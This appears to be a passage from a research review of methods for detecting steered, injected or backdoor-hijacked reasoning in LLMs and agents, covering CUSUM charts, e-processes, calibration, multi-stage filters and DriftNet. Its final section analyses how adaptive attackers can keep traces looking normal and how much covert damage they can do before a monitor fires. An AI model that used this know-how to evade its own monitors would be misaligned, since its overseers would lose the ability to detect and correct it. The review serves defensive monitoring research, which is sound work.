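Sadhuka and colleagues found a clear advantage for e-valuator. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, they set the false alarm limit at 40%. E-valuator detected 78% of failed runs, while a calibrated threshold on the raw verifier scores detected 36%. On mathematics problems with a 30% limit, e-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to detect a failure, against at least 6.8 for the alternatives.

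Differences between the verifiers probably explain part of the disagreement. For HotpotQA, Sadhuka and colleagues asked a general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to estimate the probability of success after each tool call. For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues used a specialized verifier. If a verifier reads everything written so far and judges it well, its latest score already combines the evidence, so a sequential test adds little.

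Surprisal and the distance between sentences describe only the latest part of a trace, so a monitor using them still needs a CUSUM or something similar to accumulate evidence. The operator can then calibrate one threshold for the CUSUM total. This combination seems the most practical for detecting steering, although neither study tested attacks on reasoning, and their false alarm targets are hundreds of times higher than 0.008%.

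### Repeated tests on an endless stream

Monitoring for drift across sessions makes repeated testing a bigger problem, because the stream has no natural end. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied the common practice of using a language model as a judge to score a product's replies. Scores may drop because the product has become worse, or only because the judge has changed. To tell these apart, Li had the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labeled examples. Changes in the product can't affect those scores.

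Li then compared several ways to monitor them, using 60 simulated streams for each of two datasets:

| Method | Unchanged streams with a false alarm | Detection of a slightly more lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% and 67% | 73% and 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley chart | 8% and 3% | 8% and 40% |
| E-process | 3% and 3% | 97% and 83% |

The z-test used a 5% significance level and ran again after every new observation, with no correction for repeated testing. A single test at that level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but 27 independent tests have a 75% chance of at least one. Tests on a rolling window overlap, so this probability rises more slowly as tests are repeated. Some of the test's apparent detections came before the judge had changed.

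The Page–Hinkley chart, a close relative of CUSUM, kept false alarms low once Li calibrated it on 60 additional unchanged streams. Classical charts can therefore control false alarms on a stream of fixed length, but in this experiment doing so made the chart poor at detecting a small change.

A trace monitor that relies on a verifier could use the same safeguard. If the verifier's scores for a fixed set of traces start to change, the operator should recalibrate the threshold. The set needs to be large enough and rescored often enough to detect the change. Li's e-process caught the lenient judge in only 7% of runs when it had 50 examples and rescored one for every 20 new items. The results in the table come from 200 examples, with one rescored for every five new items.

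Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, address changes that the operator can't specify in advance. Their monitor starts a new bet of 1 at every observation and adds up the wealth from all the bets:

Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ)

A classifier estimates what has changed from past observations. The return rₜ is the classifier's score for the latest observation minus its average score on a calibration sample. The monitor alarms when M reaches 1/α. As the calibration sample grows, this threshold guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α. This guarantee is weaker than that of an e-process because it limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever having one.

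Zhou and colleagues tested the method on restaurant reviews, bird photographs and AI-drafted clinical notes. With only 30 calibration examples, the adaptive monitors generally detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed target. Even a fixed monitor that used a written description of the correct change was slow on the restaurant reviews.

Learning the change from the data could help detect new attacks. However, the monitor starts betting only after 30 to 75 observations, so it is much better suited to detecting drift across sessions than to monitoring a single 40-step trace. The method also assumes that observations are independent, but the steps of a trace are not.

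### What a false alarm limit leaves out

Calibrated thresholds are reliable only when new normal traces resemble the calibration sample. With 99 calibration traces, conformal calibration treats a new normal trace as equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a one in 100 chance of scoring higher than all the others. This is true if the traces are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If users start to ask harder questions, new traces may score near the top much more often.

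*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) proposes an e-process for detecting theft of a model's parameters. According to the paper, the method's guarantee requires calibration and monitoring to use the same distribution of prompts, model, hardware and serving software. The calibration data must also come from a period when the operator knew that the server was not compromised.

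A change in the mix of tasks, as in the exam-season example, can also push the false alarm rate above the limit. If the rate is 0.1% for lookup questions and 4.6% for maths problems, a rise in maths from 20% to 40% of the traffic raises the overall rate from 1% to 1.9%. Setting a separate threshold for each task type prevents this, but a 0.008% target then requires about 12,500 normal traces of each type.

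Limiting false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor detects attacks. A monitor that never raises an alarm meets any false alarm limit, and one that flags 1% of traces at random meets a 1% limit while catching only 1% of attacks. Schirmer and colleagues show that an operator can instead use labelled unsafe examples to set a threshold that limits missed detections. The false alarm rate then depends on how well the monitor's scores separate safe from unsafe examples. In their results, the false alarm rate was high when the limit on missed detections was low.

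For steering, this would require a sample of steered traces that resembles future attacks. Such a sample is much harder to get than a representative sample of normal traces, because attackers can change their methods in response to the monitor.

### From an alarm to a response

A single threshold is unlikely to give both a high detection rate and very few false alarms, so large AI companies use several stages. *Exstill* (2026) summarises how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen traffic for harmful content. They run a low-compute check on everything and a stronger check on whatever the first one flags. For questions about biology, OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier, then a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the response.

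*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a system whose first stage, a probe on the model's hidden states, has two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model decides those in between. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model, which uses more compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers calibrated their two-stage system as a whole so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Calibrating each stage separately would leave the combined false alarm rate unknown.

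A change chart could serve as the low-compute first stage. For instance, the CUSUM on prompt entropy in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) could select prompts for a safety classifier to check.

In the example service, the chart passes on 80 steered traces and 9,999 normal ones. Suppose a second check catches 90% of the steered traces it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones. If the two checks make independent errors, 72 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula:

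share of true alarms = ΩΛ₁Λ₂ / (1 + ΩΛ₁Λ₂)

Ω is the ratio of steered to normal traces, and each Λ is a check's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. With Λ₁ at 80 and Λ₂ at 90, adding the second check raises the share of alarms that are true from 0.8% to 42%.

This improvement is fragile. If the second check just repeats the chart's result in one case out of ten, more than 1,000 false alarms remain.

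| Stage | Steered traces | Normal traces | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the chart | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| After an independent second check | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| After a second check that repeats the chart's verdict in 10% of cases | 73 | 1,090 | 6% |

*Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same model often fail on the same inputs. A chart and a language model that reads for meaning should have fewer failures in common, but the language model might dismiss a true OverThink alarm because the decoy problem is harmless. The second check should therefore test both whether the reasoning serves the user's request and whether it contains anything dangerous.

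No later stage can catch an attack that the chart misses. *Escalate or Close* (2026) measured such losses on attacks against web servers. When a fast model called Jev read every request, it escalated 99% of path-traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside the permitted folders. The share fell to 19% when a simple text classifier chose the 20% of requests that Jev would read.

A first stage of rules that ranked requests by how unusual they were, without training on attacks, worked much better and brought the figure to 97%. These rules are the closest equivalent to a change chart. But the same system escalated only 29% of attacks that bypassed a login, because the rules scored most of them the same as an ordinary request.

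Sometimes the operator can afford to skip the cheap stage. *Escalate or Close* estimates that running Jev on ten million short requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year. The cost grows with the number of tokens, so running it on one million traces a day, at 6,000 tokens each, would cost about the same. However, a model of Jev's size may not judge reasoning traces well, and a larger model would cost more.

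Random checks of unflagged traces won't reveal how many attacks the chart misses when attacks are this rare. In the example, the chart misses 20 attacks among about 990,000 unflagged traces, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain 0.2 missed attacks on average. Planting known attacks in the traffic gives a much better estimate of the miss rate, at least for those kinds of attack.

Human review is practical only after the independent second check. At ten minutes per alarm, the chart's 10,079 alarms would occupy about 210 full-time reviewers, while the 172 that remain after the second check would occupy about four. An agent may also act before reviewers finish. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends, which helps with investigation but is too late to block an action.

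Stopping the task at the first alarm would be faster, but false alarms would discard useful work. When Sadhuka and colleagues let e-valuator stop runs on mathematics problems, one setting saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%, because it also stopped solutions that would have been correct.

For a live agent, a chart alarm could instead pause only actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a password change, while the second check runs. If that check also finds a problem, the system can suspend the whole task until a reviewer decides whether to resume it. Most of the chart's 9,999 false alarms would then cause at most a short delay, and about 100 tasks a day would wait for a reviewer unnecessarily.

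## Testing detection: what the experiments found

No published study appears to have run a control chart or a change-point test on reasoning traces that a prompt has steered. Among the nearest experiments, a few examine manipulated reasoning with another kind of detector, and others run a CUSUM on ordinary reasoning, agents' actions, prompts or long conversations. The simulation by Narayanan and Nagaraj is less similar still, because it used random vectors in place of a language model.

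In these experiments, charts did best when behaviour changed abruptly and stayed changed. They often missed brief changes, as well as changes to the content of a tool result or answer that didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

### Manipulated reasoning

In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) annotated 4,155 reasoning chains, some from ordinary benchmarks and some produced under four published attacks, which either redirected the reasoning to a wrong conclusion or made it needlessly long. They sorted the faults into nine types, including loops, departures from the goal and conclusions without supporting steps, and found that each attack produced a distinctive mix. This is encouraging for statistical monitoring, because a chart could in principle track the number of such faults.

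Their own detector, however, is a language model prompted with a list of the nine types. It checks the meaning of each step as the target model writes it. On a test set of 450 chains, the best version located the faulty step 87.11% of the time and rarely flagged correct reasoning. It beat the best process reward model, a verifier trained to grade reasoning steps, by more than 19%. The experiment compared it only with verifiers and hallucination detectors, so it is unknown whether a chart would have found the same steps.

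Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested the simpler method of asking a reasoning model whether somebody had tampered with its trace. They used four open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, altered half of the traces, and warned the models that this might have happened. Accuracy was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was often not statistically significant, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a trace. Without the warning, accuracy was at chance. The models were no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to traces from other models.

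Napa and colleagues also told the models what kind of edit had been made and asked them to locate it. On one set of exam questions, the models found an inserted irrelevant step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, but found a deleted or paraphrased step only a few percent of the time. Von Recum and colleagues found that models briefly expressed more doubt in the sentences after most kinds of edit, so a chart might detect a disturbance that the model would not report if asked.

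The closest thing to a change-point test on hijacked reasoning is InertiaGuard, which compares the change in a model's answer probabilities with the uncertainty along the way. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* defines the score for the text between two cuts, i and j, as

BI = (sum of the token entropies between i and j) − D(pⱼ ‖ pᵢ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are the probabilities of the possible answers at the two cuts and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low score means that the model changed its mind with little hesitation. Suppose a model goes from 95% confidence in one of two answers to 95% confidence in the other over 30 tokens, so that D is 2.65. If the entropy averages 0.3 per token, the score is 9 − 2.65 = 6.35. If it averages 0.05, the score is 1.5 − 2.65 = −1.15. The detector takes the lowest score of any stretch that depends on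 the image in the question, and flags the trace if that score is below the threshold.

The backdoors in this study were triggered by something in the image, such as a logo. The vision model would start reasoning correctly, write something like "Wait, let me think", and switch to the attacker's answer. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, InertiaGuard caught an average of 97.2% of the hijacked traces on two datasets like those used to train the backdoors, and 89.5% on two others. The next table gives the AUROC range across all four datasets.

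| Monitor | Two ReShift backdoors | BadToken and ReWire backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the first token | 0.86–0.99 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Perplexity of the trace | 0.59–0.94 | 0.39–0.56 |
| Language model reading the trace | 0.76–0.97 | 0.76–0.98 |
| InertiaGuard | 0.98–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 |

First-token entropy detected one family of attacks very well but was useless against the rest, so a good result on a single attack is weak evidence that a signal works in general. The language model was more consistent, but it performed poorly on the two unfamiliar datasets. On those datasets, even a version that was also given the image caught only 9% to 79% of hijacks at the 5% setting, depending on the attack, while InertiaGuard caught 83% to 96%.

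The researchers also found that entropy rose when a model reconsidered its reasoning in a clean trace and fell when a backdoor took over. That difference may not carry over to prompt attacks. Fine-tuning had taught these models to write the hijacking turn, which would explain their confidence, whereas a model that meets a planted instruction for the first time may be less certain. The dependence on images is a smaller obstacle, because removing that condition lowered the average AUROC only to 0.989 on the familiar datasets and 0.959 on the others. A bigger obstacle is that the method works best with a fixed list of possible answers, which an agent deciding what to do next doesn't have.

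### Agents that obey an injection

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) addresses the attack that matters most for agents, an instruction planted in a tool result. The detector reads the agent's log, which records the stated thought, the tool call and the result at each step. A small neural network labels each step as benign, as the injection point, as hijacked or as a resisted injection. The network also receives a few facts about each action, such as whether it sends anything to an address outside the user's contacts. Unlike a control chart, the network was trained on thousands of labelled attacks.

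DriftNet caught 763 of 775 successful attacks in a test set of 1,722 logs with tasks absent from the training data. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.983. It identified the exact step where the attack entered in 98.7% of attacked logs. It flagged none of the 218 logs in which the agent read an injection and ignored it, whereas an alarm based on the attack text alone would have flagged them.

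A comparison with a simpler detector shows that the order of events matters a lot. A classifier that used only six totals per log, such as the number of outside recipients and suspicious keywords, caught 57.9% of the attacks. When the agent obeyed the attacker for a step or two and then returned to its task, that classifier caught 11.1% and DriftNet caught 98.6%. Short deviations are therefore detectable, at least by a system that has seen many examples and can compare each action with the task. The logs have only 3 to 11 steps, so a CUSUM would have very little to add up.

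These scores probably overstate how well DriftNet would do in practice. One language model generated all the logs, and a simple lookup of the people and organisations mentioned in them can separate attacked from other logs with 86% accuracy. DriftNet's text embeddings could be picking up the same pattern. DriftNet flagged 14 of the 947 logs without a successful attack, or 1.5%. At that rate, the earlier million-trace example would produce about 15,000 false alarms a day.

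### CUSUM on ordinary reasoning

Two studies ran a CUSUM on real reasoning traces, but no attacker had manipulated those traces. Both studies used a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and tried to detect when its mathematical reasoning was going badly.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested ways to stop unpromising traces early and take a majority vote among the rest. The experiment used 16 traces for each of 500 problems, with the model's confidence recorded at every token. One method used a CUSUM to detect a lasting drop in confidence from a baseline set by four complete traces for the same problem. This method did no better than generating fewer traces with the same compute, and neither did an existing method that stops a trace when its average confidence over 2,048 tokens falls too low.

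The lowest 2,048-token average of confidence in a trace mostly measured the trace's length. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, it distinguished correct from incorrect traces about as well as chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.52 on the two sets of problems. Length matters because confidence drifts slowly, so a longer trace has more chances to reach a low point. Within long traces from one set, the lowest average fell by 0.74 between token 2,048 and token 6,144. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens, which kept the same values but removed the drift, it fell by 0.15.

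A CUSUM's highest total should grow with trace length for the same reason. Attacks such as OverThink also change the length, so a detector that scores well on steered traces may only be measuring length. The simplest check is to test how well length alone separates steered traces from normal ones.

Mallappa also found that confidence dropped by 1.3 standard deviations at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, so a single dip does not indicate a problem. Incorrect traces had slightly more of these words. On one set, they had 6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in correct traces. In a 4,000-token trace, that is about 27 instead of 23, a difference smaller than the random variation expected between two traces of the same kind.

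The other study also repaired the reasoning. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) used a compressed version of the same model, which sometimes gets stuck repeating itself. It scored overlapping 64-token windows for uncertainty and repetition, and compared each score with normal scores from the same part of a trace. When a CUSUM-like total crossed its threshold, the system went back to an earlier point and had the model try again with settings that discouraged repetition.

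On 500 competition problems, each attempted three times, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, and token use rose by 5%. A control that intervened at random points scored 54.60%, although it also intervened less often. On a harder set of problems, accuracy was almost unchanged, going from 16.67% to 16.60%.

On the harder set, the researchers had to raise the threshold from 11.4 to 47.7 to keep the alarm rate on healthy traces near 5%, although the model was the same and both sets consisted of mathematics problems. Some of the difference may be sampling error, because the first threshold was based on only 62 healthy traces. Even so, a threshold that is right for one kind of problem can be wrong for another. The CUSUM's estimate of where the trouble began didn't improve the repair. In one of the three runs, accuracy was 56.2% when the repair used the estimate and 56.8% when it always went back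 1,024 tokens.

### CUSUM on the behaviour of agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports the largest test of a CUSUM on agents, covering 2,823 episodes, each a complete attempt at a task. The monitor learns only from healthy runs. It predicts the next step from three groups of measurements: an embedding of the agent's output, the uncertainty of its tokens, and details such as which tool it called. A CUSUM for each group adds up the prediction errors, and the highest of the three totals sets off the alarm. Dubey then deliberately caused failures and recorded how many the monitor caught in nine collections of episodes.

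| Failure | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors lead to more tool errors | 17–100% |
| The agent abruptly changes its goal | 66–86% in four of the five collections that had it |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5–50% |
| A search returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

The change of goal is the failure most like a hijacking, and the monitor detected it fairly well. But when the goal shifted slowly, every monitor that scored one step at a time missed it. The last two rows are content failures, in which the agent may behave exactly as before while using bad information. Adding measurements of the content, such as whether a result was relevant to the query, raised detection of content failures from 27% to 58%.

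Dubey also removed the token-uncertainty measurements, and the AUROC did not change. This suggests that detection can work for customers of closed models, who can't get token probabilities. It also weakens the case for charting entropy or surprisal, at least in agents, where most of the useful signal seems to come from the tool calls and their results.

The monitor depended heavily on its baseline. Dubey calibrated it on one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and used it on another, Llama 3.1 8B, doing the same tasks. The AUROC was 0.527, close to guessing, and the monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885. Fitting takes under two seconds, so most of the work in recalibrating is collecting new healthy runs.

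The monitors had more trouble detecting spontaneous failures than planted ones. In 30 runs with the model set to sample more randomly than usual, 11 failed, and the monitors ranked those failures no higher than healthy runs. In seven of the 11, the agent stopped without giving an answer, which a five-line program caught every time. Eleven failures are too few for a firm conclusion, but they give reason to distrust detection rates based only on planted faults.

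#### A model judge and fixed checks

Dubey compared the monitor with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read agents' steps and judged them. On 161 prompts, the judge caught 54.8% of the failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of the healthy cases. It caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases where corrupted information had entered the agent's context. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in the same collection but did badly on the two other content failures in the table.

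The monitor and the judge miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them, but how they are combined matters. Dubey simulated a system in which the monitor decides when to call the judge. With the judge's measured error rates, the system made 6% as many calls as judging every step and kept 43% of the detections. An earlier version of the simulation, which assumed a judge that catches 90% of failures, kept 82% of them.

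Fixed rules did better than either on tasks where they applied. These agents had to gather figures and report a total, so a program could recompute the total from the tool results and confirm that the agent had made every necessary call. On the same runs:

| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing the total and checking for missing calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

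Dubey wrote the rules after looking at failures in those runs, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the monitor. On 120 new runs, the unchanged rules caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. Zero false alarms in 127 healthy runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 2.3%, so the experiments don't establish the very low rate that a large service would need.

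A steered agent may report a correct total, so these rules wouldn't catch it. Similar rules could check, for example, whether a payment goes to someone the user named. DriftNet's check for outside recipients is of this kind.

#### Repair after an alarm

Dubey also tested whether detection could lead to repair. When the fixed rules found a problem, the system returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts and let it continue from there. Among 55 runs with wrong answers, retrying alone fixed 16%, while telling the agent which rule it had broken fixed 45%. Adding the details, which often included the correct total, fixed 36%, so the benefit did not come from being given the answer. Over all 120 runs, naming the broken rule raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and did not make any correct run wrong.

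The CUSUM monitor's alarms led to fewer repairs. In a small trial with 25 runs and five kinds of failure, retrying fixed four of the five changes of goal and none of the other failures. When a tool was broken, the agent got the same bad result again. Similarly, if the system responds to a prompt injection by going back to a point before the agent read the hostile page, the agent may well read it again, so the repair would also have to block the page. It is therefore important to know where the attack entered, and DriftNet's logs show that finding the entry point is possible when the attack text is available to read.

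### CUSUM on hostile prompts

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* tests a control chart against attacks, but both the attacks and the monitoring are on the prompt instead of the reasoning. Each attack is a harmful request followed by a suffix that a search algorithm has tuned to get past the model's refusals. The detector, CPD Online, runs a CUSUM on the model's entropy at each token of the user's message. Its baseline is the median and MAD of the entropy on the operator's system prompt.

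The researchers tested CPD Online on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts. They chose harmless prompts with a spread of perplexity similar to that of the attacks, so overall perplexity couldn't be used to tell the two apart. Its F1 score ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across six models. The best alternative, which looked for short stretches of high perplexity, scored 0.74 to 0.83. Flagging every prompt would score 0.67, because half of them were attacks.

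Most of the improvement came from accumulating evidence. On LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers tried entropy and surprisal, each with a CUSUM and with a simple limit on the highest single token:

| Rule | F1 with entropy | F1 with surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 0.818 | 0.874 |
| Highest single token | 0.699 | 0.734 |

The advantage of surprisal probably won't carry over to reasoning traces, where the model picks its own tokens and surprisal averages out to entropy.

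CPD Online was good at locating the attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, every alarm on an attack prompt came inside the suffix. These attacks made up 79.6% of the prompts that set off an alarm, and the other 20.4% were harmless. These figures and the F1 score imply that the detector flagged roughly one harmless prompt in five. The researchers had set the threshold to maximise F1 on a test in which half the prompts were attacks, and a real service would need a much higher threshold.

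The experiments used no allowance (k = 0), which gave better results than the usual k = 0.5 on nearly every model. But a zero allowance also lets the total rise over a long harmless prompt, so part of the score may reflect prompt length.

Performance on unfamiliar attacks is harder to judge. When the researchers set the threshold without one family of attacks and then tested on that family, the average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the perplexity method's score. Much of that drop occurred because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lowered F1 more. With 200 attacks, F1 would drop to about 0.57 even if the error rates stayed the same.

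As a first stage before the safety classifier Llama Guard, CPD Online cut calls to two versions of the classifier by only 17% to 22% on 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of which were attacks. A different threshold raised the savings to 34% and 42% with almost the same F1. Even then, the classifier had to process more than half of the prompts, whereas the chart in the earlier million-trace example passed on only 1% of the traces.

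The six models are versions of LLaMA-2, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, released in 2023 and 2024, and none is a reasoning model. The study also leaves out injections that arrive through tool results. It is good evidence that a CUSUM can find a long stretch of unusual text in a prompt, but it provides no information about the reasoning that follows.

### Short, slow and early changes

In Dubey's results, the CUSUM monitor's advantage over a simpler monitor was larger when a change lasted longer. The simpler monitor measured how unusual each step was without considering earlier steps. In 1,002 episodes with planted failures, the CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher than the simpler monitor's when the episode ended within three steps of the failure, 14 points higher with four to eight steps left, and 40 points higher with nine or more.

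Many real failures don't last that long. When Dubey applied the monitor to AFTraj-2K, a benchmark from another research group, it caught 4.8% of the failed runs at a 5% false alarm rate, about the same as flagging runs at random. The AUROC was 0.745, so failed runs tended to score higher than healthy ones, but seldom high enough to cross the threshold. In 61% of the failed runs, the episode ended within three steps of the failure, and the monitor caught none of these. It caught 51% of the runs with nine or more steps left after the failure, but these made up only 6.9% of the failed runs.

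On ATBench, a second outside benchmark, the monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used more access than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information, which shows the monitor's weakness at detecting problems with content.

In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) studied how reasoning fails over a whole conversation. Three models kept track of things like warehouse stock over 100 turns and answered a question at each turn. With the full conversation in their input, their accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within 20 turns. For GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also measured how similar repeated attempts at the same answer were. Similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 as accuracy fell. This happened because the model had settled on a wrong version of the facts and reasoned from it consistently,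 so a chart that tracks erratic reasoning would have shown an improvement.

The collapse also made calibration difficult. It began in the first few turns, before a chart could form a baseline, and it happened even in the conversations meant to serve as normal examples. In most set-ups, no threshold on accuracy could keep false alarms below 5%. A trace steered from its first token presents the same difficulty.

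Şenol then removed the collapse by giving the models a correct summary of the facts at every turn, and changed the difficulty of the questions at set points instead. A CUSUM on the model's accuracy detected the change in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with another. An operator would not even have this signal, since measuring accuracy requires knowing the right answers.

The chart's design was partly at fault. It averaged accuracy over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A redesigned CUSUM that used the first 30 turns as its baseline caught 14 of the 18 changes with the first model and 15 with the second. With the first model, it also raised false alarms in 3 of the 12 conversations where the difficulty stayed constant. When it instead tracked the coherence of the reasoning, which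 an operator could measure, it caught only 5 and 8, respectively.

The rest of the difficulty is that a single conversation holds little evidence. For a test on the average of W right-or-wrong answers from each of m conversations, Şenol derives the smallest drop in accuracy that the test can reliably detect:

δ ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √(mW)

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. The z values are points on the normal curve set by the false alarm rate α and the detection rate β. If accuracy starts at 0.8 and W is 20, a single test with 5% false alarms and 80% detection needs a drop of at least 0.24 in one conversation. With six conversations, a drop of 0.10 is enough. A chart that checks after every turn needs a larger drop. In simulations of the charts Şenol used, detection in one conversation required a drop of about 0.5, but the real drops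 were 0.1 to 0.3.

Pooling could therefore help to detect a campaign that steers many conversations at once, but not a single hijacked task.

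## Testing against attackers who keep traces looking normal

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker did nothing to avoid the particular monitor being tested. An adaptive attacker knows a monitor is present and shapes the attack to stay within its limits. The choice of attacks can therefore mislead people evaluating a monitor, which is the general point of *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute.

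### The most that any monitor can detect

Statistics sets a limit on detection that holds for every monitor, however clever. Let P be the distribution of normal traces and Q the distribution of steered ones. A monitor flags some set of traces, A, so its false alarm rate is P(A) and its detection rate is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any set:

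TV = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It follows that

detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ TV

*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies the same bound to detectors of AI-generated images. If a monitor uses only certain measurements of each trace, then P and Q are the distributions of those measurements. The distance between P and Q can't be larger than the distance between the distributions of full traces, and may be much smaller.

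Total variation is hard to calculate for something as complicated as a trace, but Pinsker's inequality bounds it using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D:

TV ≤ √(D/2)

Here D covers the whole trace and is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If D is 0.02, TV is at most √0.01 = 0.1, so the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 10 percentage points. A monitor that flags 4% of normal traces would catch at most 14% of steered ones. Catching more would require measuring something that the attack changes more.

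*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used this bound to show that the best possible AUROC for detecting AI-written text falls as the distributions of human and AI text get closer. At a TV of 0.1, the AUROC is at most 0.595. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) replied that even a small difference becomes detectable with enough independent samples. Both are correct, so detecting manipulated reasoning depends heavily on how much evidence a single trace contains.

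### A small shift over 40 steps

Suppose that steering raises every score in a 40-step trace by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the scores are independent and normally distributed. Each step contributes a divergence of 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats, for a total of 0.8 nats over the trace. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between the detection and false alarm rates to at most 63 percentage points. The exact maximum for this example is 47 points.

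The best possible test adds up all 40 scores. Steering raises the sum by 0.2 × √40 = 1.26 of its own standard deviations. For a 4% false alarm rate, the limit has to be 1.75 standard deviations above normal, which gives

detection rate = Φ(1.26 − 1.75) ≈ 31%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The CUSUM from the 12-step example catches about 18% at roughly the same false alarm rate. It does worse because its allowance subtracts 0.5 at every step, more than the attack adds. A better-tuned chart could close some of the gap, but no chart could exceed 31%.

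The limit changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Best possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| Neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 16% |
| The false alarm rate is 0.008% instead of 4% | 0.6% |
| The monitor tests ten steered traces together | 99% |

In the earlier service with 100 steered traces a day among a million, a monitor with a 0.008% false alarm rate would typically catch at most one of the steered traces. Pooling ten traces nearly solves this, but the operator has to know which ten belong together, perhaps because they came from the same user or drew on the same web page.

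### Attacks that last a long time

An attacker who maintains a constant shift adds evidence at every step. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) defines an attack as stealthy if its average divergence per step stays below a limit. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) points out that the total divergence can then keep growing, so a monitor may eventually detect the attack. To keep the total divergence fixed as the number of steps n grows, the attacker has to make the shift at each step proportional to 1/√n. The sum of the shifts can still grow in proportion to √n.

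*Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyzes a CUSUM facing an attacker who knows the required average run length, γ, and chooses the size of the shift accordingly. The paper defines damage as the shift multiplied by the average time to detection. A larger shift does more damage per step but triggers an alarm sooner. The maximum total damage, which the attacker reaches by balancing these two effects, is proportional to √γ.

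The next table uses their formulas, treating one unit of time as one step. Damage is measured in standard deviations, summed over steps. The chart is tuned to the exact shift in each case, which favors the defender.

| Average steps between false alarms | Damage from a one-sigma shift | Greatest damage from any constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 24 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 77 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 768 |

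Lorden's formula assumes a fixed shift, for which making false alarms much rarer adds little detection delay. If an attacker adjusts the shift, making false alarms 100 times rarer allows ten times as much damage. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves a related result for measurements that arrive in separate steps. A suitable attack can make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ, whereas the delay for a fixed shift grows only with log γ.

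These results are most relevant to drift across sessions and to agents that run for thousands of steps, because a 40-step trace ends long before such a slow attack could do its greatest damage. The definition of damage also assumes that harm builds up gradually, so it fits poorly when harm is sudden, as with a stolen password.

### Baselines that update themselves

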